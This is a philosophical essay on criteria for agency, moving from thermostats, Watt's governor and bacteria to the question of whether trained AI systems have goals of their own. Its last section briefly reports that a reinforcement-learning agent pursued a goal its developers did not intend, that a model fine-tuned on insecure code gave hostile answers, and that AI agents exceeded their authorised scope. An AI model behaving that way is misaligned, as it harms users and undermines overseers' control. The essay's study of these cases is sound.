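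Suppose a regulator keeps a room comfortable by heating it when it is freezing or chilly and cooling it when it is hot. The regulator's response is a coarse-graining of the state of the room. Now suppose there are two equally good heaters, and the regulator picks one at random whenever the room needs heating. It controls the temperature just as well, but the state of the room no longer determines its response. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators, although the title of Conant and Ashby's paper refers to all of them.

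The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends a similar idea to living things in general. According to the principle, a system that persists behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, which measures how badly its sensory input fits a model of what causes that input. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy becomes a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. A system can reduce these errors by revising its estimates or by acting to change its input. For example, an overheated animal that "expects" a normal body temperature can meet that expectation by moving into the shade. The theory therefore represents the animal's goals as expectations.

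### The governor that infers

Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage gradually closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as a model of how a system could regulate something without measuring it and calculating what to do next.

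Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that the free energy principle applies to the governor anyway. Let y be the angle of the arms, y₀ the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its load, and x a hidden state of the engine that supposedly produces the angle. The governor's "model" of the engine is

y = x + noise

x′ = −α(x − y₀) + noise

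On this model, the hidden state returns to y₀ at a rate set by α. If α is very large, the best estimate of x is almost always y₀, so the prediction error is y − y₀. Acting to reduce the squared error gives

a′ = −c(y − y₀)

where a is the action and c a positive constant. Ordinary mechanics gives an equation of the same form for the speed of the engine near equilibrium: when the arms are above y₀, the engine slows in proportion to the excess. One can therefore describe the governor as an agent that expects its arms to be at y₀ and acts on the engine to make this true.

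The two equations match exactly because Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision of the "sensory evidence" and the effect of the action to give c the right value. The match shows that the governor can be described this way, but it gives no reason to look for a model inside it. They call such a search a "category mistake", because the noise terms and the large value of α represent an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. If virtually any system fits the theory, they argue, fitting it explains little about cognition, though the mathematics may still be useful for connecting control theory, biology and psychology.

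*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. From an observer's point of view, the governor is a model of its environment, but a brain may have a model that it uses to make inferences. According to the paper, we are justified in saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. By that standard, the inferential description of the governor has little justification so far, because it reproduces equations engineers already had.

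### Beliefs assigned to a machine

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out when it is at least consistent to attribute beliefs to a physical system. They begin with a machine, which has a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation map assigns each state a belief, which is a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The observer also supplies a model of how that feature produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Virgo and colleagues call a machine with a consistent interpretation a reasoner.

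One of their examples is a pair of counters. Suppose that both start at 1, that i goes up by one whenever a coin lands heads, and that j goes up by one whenever it lands tails. Let h be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads. The interpretation map assigns to the state (i, j) the belief in which the probability density of h is proportional to

hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹

At (1, 1) every value of h is equally likely, which is a uniform prior. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, which raises the first exponent by one and gives the belief assigned to (i + 1, j). Tails work the same way with 1 − h. After three heads and one tail the counters stand at (4, 2), and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is i/(i + j) = 4/6, or 2/3.

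A machine can also fail to fit an interpretation. If the first counter went up by two for every head, the same map would assign the machine the wrong beliefs, because Bayes' rule raises the exponent by only one. Whether a given interpretation fits therefore depends on the machine, and experiments can test it.

However, more than one interpretation can fit. Suppose the observer assumes that the coin's probability of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4, with both equally likely at the start. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so only the difference between the counters matters. At (4, 2) the odds are 9 to 1, and the predicted chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The two interpretations nearly agree here, but after 1,000 heads and 998 tails the first interpretation gives almost exactly 1/2, while the second still gives 0.70.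 Both are consistent with Bayes' rule at every step. The counters would also behave the same way if something other than a coin drove them.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's own dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, although its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. But a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if its dynamics make some changes of state impossible. Random noise in a real cell might make every change possible, so the exact theory may apply only to idealised cells. Virgo and colleagues left versions based on approximate inference for later work.

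### From regulation to belief

Virgo and colleagues (2025) add actions and goals, and replace probabilities with possibilities, so a belief is a set of states the environment might be in. The observer chooses a good set, the combinations of system and environment states that count as success. The system is a good regulator if, from at least one starting combination, the two stay in the good set for ever.

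A simple thermostat shows how beliefs are involved. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each change, the thermostat reads the temperature. It switches the heating off at 21°C or above and on at 19°C or below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Starting with the heating on at 19°C, the room and thermostat cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If the good set is every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21, the thermostat is a good regulator.

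We can now assign to each state of the thermostat the temperatures that occur with it during the cycle:

| State of the thermostat | Belief about the room | Possible next readings | Belief after each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 after reading 20; 20 or 21 after reading 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 after reading 19; 20 or 21 after reading 20 |

The new belief always includes the actual temperature. It is vaguer than the reading, but the definition allows a reasoner to forget what it doesn't need. Both beliefs contain only temperatures in the good set, so the thermostat always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

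Virgo and colleagues proved that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. An earlier theorem in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) required the controller to observe everything about the system it controls, but the new theorem allows it to observe only part of that system. The new theorem also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, though the attributed beliefs are still about its environment.

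The theorem is too general to identify agents. A doorstop regulates a door just by being there, so it has a "belief" too, though one that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Simple robots that steer towards a light may also have models that are close to trivial, which would explain why no model is apparent inside them. But the paper gives no measure of triviality, so it doesn't settle where agency begins between the doorstop and the detective.

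### Acting differently in a different world

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe achieves something an observer might want. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

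The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way.

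Kenton and colleagues use further interventions to identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the floor was. It would still respond to changes in how to get cheese, as long as its choices could affect whether it got any. They conclude that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. They prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies agents and their goals, given several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and know about the interventions.

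A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. By the same reasoning, the link between warming and oxygen loss in *E. coli* passes the test only if we include the evolution that produced the bacterium, because the evidence shows the population, rather than any single cell, revising the link.

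The test concerns counterfactual behaviour and doesn't show where a goal came from. A delivery robot that finds a new route when a bridge closes may pass, although its owner chose the destination. Passing also doesn't show whether the robot depends on its deliveries to survive. A bacterium with fixed responses could fail even though those responses keep it alive. Counterfactual flexibility is therefore different from having goals of one's own, and Horibe and Suzuki's distinction between structural and teleological self-organisation concerns the latter.

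### Agency relative to a frame of reference

The result of Kenton and colleagues' test can also depend on which variables the investigator includes. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model that Kenton and colleagues also consider accurate contains only one.

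Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency*, treating adaptivity as a separate condition, and argue that each one requires a choice:

- **Individuality** requires a boundary. A stick can be part of the person who uses it to feel the way, or part of the surroundings.
- **Being the source of an action** requires a set of causal variables, as the actor and critic illustrate.
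- **Having a goal** requires a principle for excluding meaningless goals. Any behaviour at all is consistent with valuing every outcome equally, and even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have that output as its goal.
- **Adaptivity** requires a decision about which changes in behaviour count.

For example, Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria that left a food source once a chemical had made it unusable. The bacteria's policy changed if we define it as a response to the food outside, but stayed the same if we define it as a response to the catalyst inside them, which controlled their tumbling.

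Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, but once we choose the frame, the velocity is a matter of fact. Physics also has rules for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined their frames mathematically or given a formal proof. They give good reason to state the boundary and variables before asking whether something is an agent, but they don't show that every choice is equally good, or that no feature of agents stays the same across all reasonable choices.

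Closure of constraints may be such a feature. If we draw a boundary around a thermostat alone, nothing inside the boundary rebuilds the thermostat's metal strip. We can enlarge the boundary to include the factory and its workers, but then organisms within the system do the rebuilding.

A train moves relative to the track even if nobody is watching, so relativity to a frame avoids the regress of observers that worried Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The regress is harder to avoid for goals. Virgo and colleagues treat the good set as something an observer imposes on the system, but the observer has goals too, and it's hard to see how all goals could come from someone else's interpretation.

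### Prediction and mechanism

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi object to the whole approach on different grounds, arguing that successful prediction from the intentional stance does not reveal the mechanism that produces an action. A sailor, similarly, can predict high water from a tide table without knowing what causes tides. Ohmura and colleagues add that an observer's judgement may depend on the level of agency the observer has in mind. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense their dual-laws model tries to capture. An observer who looks only for the pursuit of a goal could miss the other three.

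They include Kenton and colleagues in this criticism, which seems only partly fair. An experimenter who changes the effects of an action and finds that the policy changes has learned something causal, not merely extrapolated from past behaviour. But the experiment doesn't identify which parts of the system cause the change. Horibe and Suzuki make a related complaint about the work on interpretation maps, which they call "primarily descriptive" because it assumes a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one arises.

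The observer theorists can accept much of this. Virgo and colleagues derive the beliefs they attribute to a system from its dynamics, rather than using those beliefs to explain how it works. The patterns in those dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real, whether or not anyone adopts it. An interpretation can also guide the search for a mechanism. Tagkopoulos and colleagues' reversal experiment, for example, grew out of the idea that *E. coli* treats warming as a sign of oxygen loss. This is a convincing defence of the intentional stance as a research method, but a less convincing account of what agency is, because an observer can usefully attribute the same goal to a bacterium and a robot, even if only the bacterium would be harmed by failing to reach it.

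Virgo and colleagues consider ways to reduce the observer's role. Researchers could study every possible boundary and goal, or score interpretations to find the best. They could also follow the theory of autopoiesis and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. This would give a bacterium a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it would also give one to the doorstop, which can easily outlast a bacterium. The doorstop stays in the good set because its material wears out slowly, whereas the bacterium has to keep replacing its parts.

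## The combined criterion and its two gaps

Horibe and Suzuki accept that an observer can describe almost anything as if it pursued a goal, but they argue that some systems also have large-scale dynamics of their own, which such a description may or may not match. Their framework therefore contains two accounts of the same system, one that the system's own workings produce and one that an observer builds. They posted it as a preprint in December 2025. Its record lists only one version and no journal publication, and published replies are hard to find.

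### Two accounts of the same parts

Both accounts start from the microscopic state, X. The system compresses X into its own macroscopic variables, V_S, which change according to its intrinsic dynamics, F_S. In *E. coli*, one such variable is the concentration of CheY-P. At each moment, it constrains the parts as a boundary condition by limiting how likely each flagellar motor is to turn clockwise. It also constrains how the parts change over time, since a rise or fall in the concentration alters the sequence of runs and tumbles.

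F_S also yields an anticipated state, V_ant. Let c be the compression and R the rule by which the parts change. In simplified notation, the loop is

V_S(t) = c(X(t))

V_ant(t + 1) = F_S(V_S(t))

X(t + 1) = R(X(t), V_S(t), noise)

V_S(t + 1) = c(X(t + 1))

Because of the noise, the actual state, V_S(t + 1), can differ from the anticipated one. This difference is the internal gap, which Horibe and Suzuki treat as a feedback signal that triggers corrections. For example, if a cell anticipates 100 units of zinc inside it but has only 80, the gap is 20 units, and the cell responds by making more transporters.

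An observer looking at the same parts chooses other variables, V_O, and builds an as-if model, F_O, of how they change. A biologist might track a bacterium's distance from a sugar source and model the cell as maximising its progress up the sugar gradient. The external gap is the difference between F_S and F_O.

According to Horibe and Suzuki, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

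1. It has a self-referential loop, in which internal coarse-graining produces macroscopic variables and downward causation carries their influence back to the parts.
2. It maintains teleological self-organisation that "is treated as organizationally distinct from externally imposed design".

We can call these the loop condition and the teleology condition.

### When regulation fails

A sick animal is still an agent, so agency can't require successful regulation. Horibe and Suzuki say that a system whose regulation fails remains an agent as long as its internal gap persists, and they describe two kinds of failure. In a loss of fidelity, the system anticipates the right state but its parts can't bring it about. Their example is chronic fatigue syndrome, in which they think inflammation disrupts the processes that would meet the body's anticipated demand for energy. In a loss of plasticity,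 the system doesn't revise its anticipations despite repeated mismatches. A person with an anxiety disorder, for instance, may keep acting on predictions of threat that conditions don't support.

This is a useful addition to the organisational account, which Fulda criticised for seeming to rule out failures short of death. An internal gap can be small or large, so it allows for such failures.

But a persistent gap doesn't distinguish a failing agent from a failing machine. If a thermostat set to 20°C has a broken heater and the room is at 12°C, the eight-degree gap persists and the thermostat keeps switching the heater on. This looks just like a loss of fidelity. Horibe and Suzuki can correctly answer that somebody else chose the 20°C, but then the difference lies in where the target came from.

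The term "anticipated state" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a target or a forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella forecasts rain without aiming at it. In the zinc example, the anticipated state is a target, and the cell does well when the gap between the anticipated and realised states closes. Horibe and Suzuki also discuss bacteria that flee reactive oxygen species, which are chemicals that damage cells. They say the intrinsic dynamics generate an anticipation of damage, and the cell escapes. If the escape succeeds, the damage doesn't happen, so the realised state differs from the anticipated one because the cell did well. They define a system's persistence as keeping the gap within bounds, but that can't be the right standard in this case.

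Horibe and Suzuki's other example of fleeing is less paradoxical. Sugars and amino acids normally attract bacteria, but a cell swims away from concentrations high enough to upset its acidity or osmotic balance. They interpret this as a response to a mismatch with the favourable conditions the cell anticipated. A second receptor that responded only to high concentrations and increased tumbling could produce the same behaviour without any anticipation. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to find something in the cell that carries the anticipated value.

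### Seven systems

Horibe and Suzuki apply their framework to seven kinds of system:

| System | Internal coarse-graining | Downward causation | Gap between F_S and F_O | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone rolling downhill | No macroscopic variable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes, compresses data into a few numbers | No, the numbers don't regulate the system | Not applicable | No |
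| Watt governor | No, direct physical coupling | Yes, arm angle constrains the valve | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No, sensors drive motors directly | No macroscopic constraint | Not applicable | No |
| Deep learning systems | Yes, latent variables or parameters | Yes, internal states constrain later outputs | No, training fits F_S to an external objective | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, biochemical networks compress states into signals | Yes, signals such as CheY-P constrain the motors | Yes, particular models don't always capture F_S | Yes, minimal |
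| Human | Yes, life stories and long-term goals | Yes, conscious intentions constrain the body | Yes, observation doesn't fully capture experience | Yes, maximal |

An observer can describe the stone as minimising its potential energy, but the stone has no intrinsic dynamics that this description could match or fail to match. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data, such as images, into a few numbers and to reconstruct the data from them. It has compression without regulation, while the governor supposedly has the reverse.

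A Braitenberg vehicle is a simple robot with sensors wired directly to its motors. If each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp and appears to want to reach it. According to Horibe and Suzuki, that goal exists only in the observer's model.

Deep learning systems, including language models, have the whole loop and fail only because their designers fit F_S to an objective from outside. The bacterium passes because its loop helps sustain its metabolism. This agrees with Barandiaran, who traces the most basic agents to the interactions that keep a protocell, a simple precursor of the cell, alive. Humans rank highest because they also make commitments and tell stories about themselves that change how they regulate their lives.

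The verdicts for the artificial systems other than deep learning seem right, but the reasons for them are weaker. In steady rotation, the angle θ between the governor's arms and its spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

where L is the length of the arms, ω the speed of the spindle and g the acceleration due to gravity. Many combinations of steam pressure and load produce the same speed, and the arms settle at the same angle for all of them. The valve then responds to the angle, whichever combination produced it. That is a summary to which a component responds, much as a motor in *E. coli* responds to CheY-P. Horibe and Suzuki themselves call the angle macroscopic, and it's hard to see how a variable could be macroscopic without summarising something.

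Working by direct physical coupling doesn't stop the governor from compressing information, since CheY-P also acts by physically binding to the motor. But the governor fails the teleology condition because it doesn't make or repair its arms or its valve. The combined criterion therefore still excludes it, though the loop condition excludes much less than the table suggests. The Braitenberg vehicle would also pass the loop condition, since the current from a light sensor adds up the effects of very many photons and sets the speed of a wheel.

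The autoencoder raises the opposite problem. The few numbers it compresses an image into determine the reconstruction, which looks like the influence on later outputs that counts as downward causation in deep learning systems. Horibe and Suzuki could say that a loop has to run over time, so that what the system does now affects the states it compresses next. An autoencoder that reconstructs a series of unrelated images has no such loop. But they would need to add this requirement to the definition, and the governor would meet it.

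The table also has only one column for a gap, and its entries concern the external gap. The internal gap, which was supposed to drive regulation, doesn't decide any of the seven verdicts. Although Horibe and Suzuki describe a spectrum from minimal to maximal agency, their definition is all or nothing. To rank a human above a bacterium, they would need a way to compare the sizes of their gaps. Their entry for humans makes this harder because it equates F_S with subjective experience, which is quite different from a rule for how macroscopic variables change.

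### Two agents at once

Horibe and Suzuki extend the framework to pairs of agents, each of which builds an as-if model of the other. In what they call predictive convergence, each agent comes to predict the other while keeping its own intrinsic dynamics. In "emergent entanglement", the interaction produces a new macroscopic variable that constrains both agents and doesn't depend in any simple way on either one's microscopic state. They suggest that this could describe the mirror game, in which two people improvise matching movements, and that an interaction might even acquire its own viability conditions.

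That last suggestion needs much more support. A conversation can constrain both speakers without renewing any of the conditions that keep it going. Horibe and Suzuki propose using measures of causal emergence to study these cases, but such measures can also be high for logic gates, so a high value wouldn't show that the interaction's continued existence was at stake.

### Putting a number on the gaps

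Horibe and Suzuki call the two gaps metrics but give no formula or unit for either. The internal gap is easier to measure. Once we know V_S and the target, we can subtract one from the other, as with the 20 units of missing zinc. If the system regulates several variables, we also have to decide how a shortage of zinc compares with, say, a change in acidity. We could weight each by its effect on the cell's chances of survival.

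The external gap takes more work because F_S and F_O are rules for different variables, so we can't simply subtract them. We could compare what they imply about something both predict. Suppose a cell's intrinsic dynamics give it a 30 per cent chance of tumbling in the next second, and an observer's model puts the chance at 50 per cent. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, gives

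0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.12 bits

A worse model, with the chance set at 90 per cent, would raise the gap to 1.49 bits, and a correct model would reduce it to zero. The cell is the same in all three cases, so the gap doesn't measure the cell's agency.

The lack of a formula is defensible, since concepts often come before measurements. People distinguished hot from cold long before anyone built a thermometer. Horibe and Suzuki also list their reliance on information-theoretic measures as a limitation, because an observer has to apply those measures from outside. This seems too cautious, since a thermometer is also outside the thing it measures, and the temperature is still a property of that thing.

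Other recent proposals make more definite claims. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines bi-predictability, a measure of how strongly a system and its environment are coupled in both directions. It adds a second quantity for determining whether a loss of coupling comes from a more variable environment or from internal states that have become hard to tell apart. It also criticises measures based on prediction error for capturing only the environment's influence on the agent. The internal gap is a prediction error of this kind if we read the anticipated state as a forecast.

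*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses channel capacity, the most information that a system's choice of action can carry about what happens outside it. The mouse on the icy floor, which slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, has a channel capacity of 0.19 bits between its choice and its next position. Without ice, the capacity would be 1 bit. A system with only one possible action scores zero, even if it looks active. The paper includes cases like this to check for false positives, along with cases in which an outside schedule could be mistaken for the system's own choice.

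However, even a precise measurement of a gap can fail to show whether a system's predictions depend on its actions. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) describes small neural networks with two predictors, only one of which receives a copy of the network's action. The gap between the predictors was 80 to 99 per cent in two phases. In one phase, the informed predictor merely compensated for a known disturbance. In the other, its predictions depended causally on the action. The size of the gap didn't distinguish the phases, but the rise in error after removal of the action input did. This gap is between two predictions, so it differs from the internal gap that Horibe and Suzuki have in mind. Still, the result suggests that researchers will learn more by disabling part of the loop than by measuring the size of the gap.

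### Agency under a perfect model

Horibe and Suzuki anticipate the objection that the external gap depends on the observer's skill. They say that the gap marks a difference in organisation and not a statistical discrepancy, and they describe three ways in which F_O and F_S could coincide:

1. Engineers choose F_O in advance and build or train the system to match it.
2. An observer's model reproduces the system's behaviour without capturing the mechanism, so a change in the environment will usually expose the difference.
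3. An observer's model captures the whole mechanism, including how the system produces its own constraints.

In the third case, a bacterium would remain an agent even if a perfect model left no gap between F_S and F_O. This is sensible, because an organism shouldn't lose its agency when somebody understands it. But it means the gap isn't necessary for agency, which conflicts with the later statement that agency is a system's capacity to sustain a gap (F_S ≠ F_O).

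The gap isn't sufficient either, as one of Horibe and Suzuki's own examples shows. The neuroscientist Anil Seth evolved simulated agents to forage in competition with one another. When he tested them alone with a forced choice between options, they still showed matching behaviour, choosing each option in proportion to the reward it gives. Horibe and Suzuki rightly cite this as evidence that a system's intrinsic dynamics reflect its history and can diverge from an observer's description. But a researcher chose the task for which these agents evolved, and the agents didn't maintain themselves, so their external gap came with constraints imposed from outside.

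F_O also plays a different role in each of these cases. It is a model that an observer tries to fit to a bacterium's existing behaviour, whereas in an engineered system it is an objective that the engineer tries to make the system fit. Similarly, a map of a town and the plan used to build it might match the finished streets equally well, so we can't tell from the match which one was made before the town.

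One could repair the criterion by comparing F_S with every fixed as-if model instead of with one observer's best attempt. Horibe and Suzuki suggest something close to this when they say that a bacterium's gap becomes detectable if the bacterium reorganises F_S to preserve its metabolism in ways that no fixed F_O could recover. Whether this works depends on what "fixed" means. If a fixed model can't include any rule for learning, then no fixed model can match a household thermostat that learns when its owners are out, either. If it can include such rules, a good enough model could predict how the bacterium reorganises itself, and the gap would disappear.

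That leaves the origin of the constraints. Fulda holds that a naturalistic account of agency must place agency among the causes of what a system does and show that biological explanation needs it. An account based on where constraints come from can meet the first requirement but doesn't yet meet the second, because a perfect model of a bacterium's mechanism would already include how its constraints are produced, and someone could use the model without calling the bacterium an agent.

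### Where the constraints come from

If the origin of the constraints decides which systems are agents, the criterion depends mostly on the teleology condition, which already contains the word "teleological". Saying that agents are systems with teleological self-organisation therefore explains little about what makes a system's goals its own. The phrase "is treated as" adds to the problem because it doesn't specify who does the treating. If an observer does, the definition again depends on the observer's interpretation.

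The circularity is fairly easy to remove, because Horibe and Suzuki say the word means that the system generates the constraints for its own maintenance. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had a similar idea, closure to efficient causation, which avoids the troublesome vocabulary. López-Díaz and Gershenson explain that a system is closed in this sense if other processes within it produce and maintain every component that causes changes in it. Closure of constraints would also remove the circularity, and it has the advantage of specifying timescales.

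The condition also has to allow an organism to have goals other than survival. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a second-order constraint, a temporary state towards which an organism's sensing and moving tend. Means-end relations connect each goal to the maintenance of the whole organisation. A bacterium could then have the goal of reaching sugar, and could fail without dying.

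"Structural self-organisation" also needs to be divided, because it covers both convection cells and trained neural networks. López-Díaz and Gershenson use the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's distinction between external purposes, which users or designers assign to things like hammers and thermostats, and the internal purposes of organisms. A convection cell usually has neither kind of purpose, whereas a trained network serves an objective that someone chose. Horibe and Suzuki can fairly reply that they only need to separate agents from everything else, and that neither a convection cell nor a trained network generates its constraints in the right way. But the evidence against each is different. We ask whether the convection cell secures the heat it needs, whereas Horibe and Suzuki also ask who chose the network's objective.

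That second question concerns history, which may not be what matters. The imagined bacterium that chemists assemble from molecules gets its constraints from a design, but from then on it rebuilds them itself, exactly as a natural bacterium does. If "origin" refers to the past, only the natural bacterium is an agent. If it refers to what renews the constraints now, both are. Horibe and Suzuki's complaint that deep learning systems are designed favours the first reading, but their emphasis on metabolic organisation favours the second, which is also more plausible. Researchers chose the reversed environment in which *E. coli* lost much of its link between warming and oxygen, and nobody would say that this made the evolved cells any less agents.

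The teleology condition also can't require every constraint to come from inside the system. Dung beetles, for example, steer by polarised light from the sky. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses them from the standpoint of field theory, Daniel McShea's view that something larger and outside an organism directs it, and argues that polarised light can direct a beetle without having any intentions. The beetle doesn't generate the light, but it builds and maintains the eyes and nerves through which the light affects its path. A stone has no such equipment, so the light wouldn't change how it rolls. The teleology condition should therefore concern the means by which a system responds to its surroundings, wherever the signals come from.

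### A version that could fail a test

Under the revised criterion, an agent has components that respond to a summary of the states of many of its parts, and the constraints that make this response possible belong to a closed set that the system itself renews. The governor responds to such a summary but doesn't renew its parts, while the three-part cell renews its parts but has none that respond to a summary. A bacterium appears to do both. The criterion no longer includes the external gap, though a biologist can still take a model's failure under new conditions as a sign that the model leaves something out.

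An investigator could test it as follows:

1. Specify the parts, the macroscopic variable and the component that responds to it before collecting any data.
2. Change the variable and see whether the component responds. Then change the details while keeping the variable the same, and check that the response stays the same. For *E. coli*, this would mean altering the concentration of CheY-P, and then altering which CheY molecules carry the phosphate.
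3. Find what carries the target, if there is one, and change it. In *E. coli*, the resting activity of the receptors is a candidate, and altering the amounts of CheR and CheB should shift it. If the cell then returns to the new level after a disturbance, its internal gap is something we can measure.
4. Test the constraints involved in the response for closure, following the steps that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose.
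5. Run the same tests on a governor, a heated liquid and a thermostat that learns. If any of them passes, the criterion is too loose.

Such tests could show that a particular bacterium isn't an agent by this standard, which the original criterion doesn't allow. They wouldn't settle whether agency should require a summary at all. Suppose each zinc transporter in a cell closed whenever a zinc ion was bound to a site on its inner side. Most transporters would be closed when zinc was plentiful and open when it was scarce. The cell would regulate its zinc, and if its constraints also formed a closed set, it would probably count as an agent for Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. But each transporter would respond only to the ion at its own site, and no component would respond to the overall amount of zinc.

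Horibe and Suzuki would have to exclude this cell or explain why it contains a summary after all. They could say that a cell without summaries can only respond to what each part meets locally and will be more vulnerable to chance, as Flack's argument about the macaques suggests. These are good reasons to expect organisms to summarise their own states, but they don't show that a cell that managed without one would have no goals of its own.

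## Whether artificial systems meet the criterion

Language models are neural networks that predict text, and world models are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. Both seem to have components that respond to a summary of many detailed states, which is half of the revised criterion. Horibe and Suzuki nevertheless deny that such systems are agents. Their argument runs as follows:

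1. These systems compress their inputs into internal variables.
2. Those variables constrain what the systems do next.
3. Training fits the rule by which the variables change to an objective that other people chose.
4. A system doesn't generate its own goals if other people chose the objective that shaped its dynamics.
5. An agent must generate its own goals.
6. Therefore, these systems are not agents.

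In a world model that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018, a compressed summary of the input influences what the system does. The model learned a car-racing game from images, each made up of 12,288 numbers. One network compressed each image into 32 numbers, and a small controller steered the car using these and a running memory of earlier ones. Different images compressed to the same 32 numbers would therefore have the same effect on the controller if its memory was also the same. A language model similarly turns its context, the text it has received and produced so far, into internal variables and uses them to predict the next word or part of a word. It then adds the prediction to the context, where it affects every later prediction.

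Developers first train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes its inputs, so that its predictions match text written by people. They then often ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the model to favour answers that the second network scores highly. Horibe and Suzuki regard this use of human feedback as a particularly clear case of outside control, because people's evaluations directly shape the model's dynamics.

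### Whether it matters who set the standard

Natural selection also shaped bacteria by an outside standard. Bacteria that left more descendants became more common, much as training keeps the changes that improve a network's score. If being shaped by an outside standard prevents a system from having its own goals, then bacteria don't have their own goals either.

One could reply that people choose what a network learns, whereas nobody chose the standard in evolution. Jaeger (2023) draws this contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that an algorithm always acts on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objective, while nobody told organisms to stay alive.

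But the absence of a designer isn't enough to give a system goals. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a working computer containing an exact copy of a trained language model, nobody would have chosen the copy's objective. Yet it would answer questions just as the original does and have no more to gain from doing so. So, as with the bacterium that chemists assemble from molecules, the argument has to concern what a system's activity does for it now, whoever shaped it.

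### Goals that developers did not intend

A trained system can also pursue something other than its training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives a simple example. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They rewarded the system for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end.

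In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found a much broader change in language models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The training objective was to reproduce the examples, none of which called for hostility towards people. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope.

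Horibe and Suzuki say that optimisation removes the gap between a system's intrinsic dynamics and its designers' objective. These results count against that claim, as does their own example of Seth's foraging agents, which kept habits from their evolutionary past. Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside also needs qualifying, because the game-playing system's designers did not give it the goal of running to the end of the level. He could answer that the pattern was already in its training data, but the link between warming and oxygen loss was also in the surroundings of *E. coli* before the bacteria came to use it.

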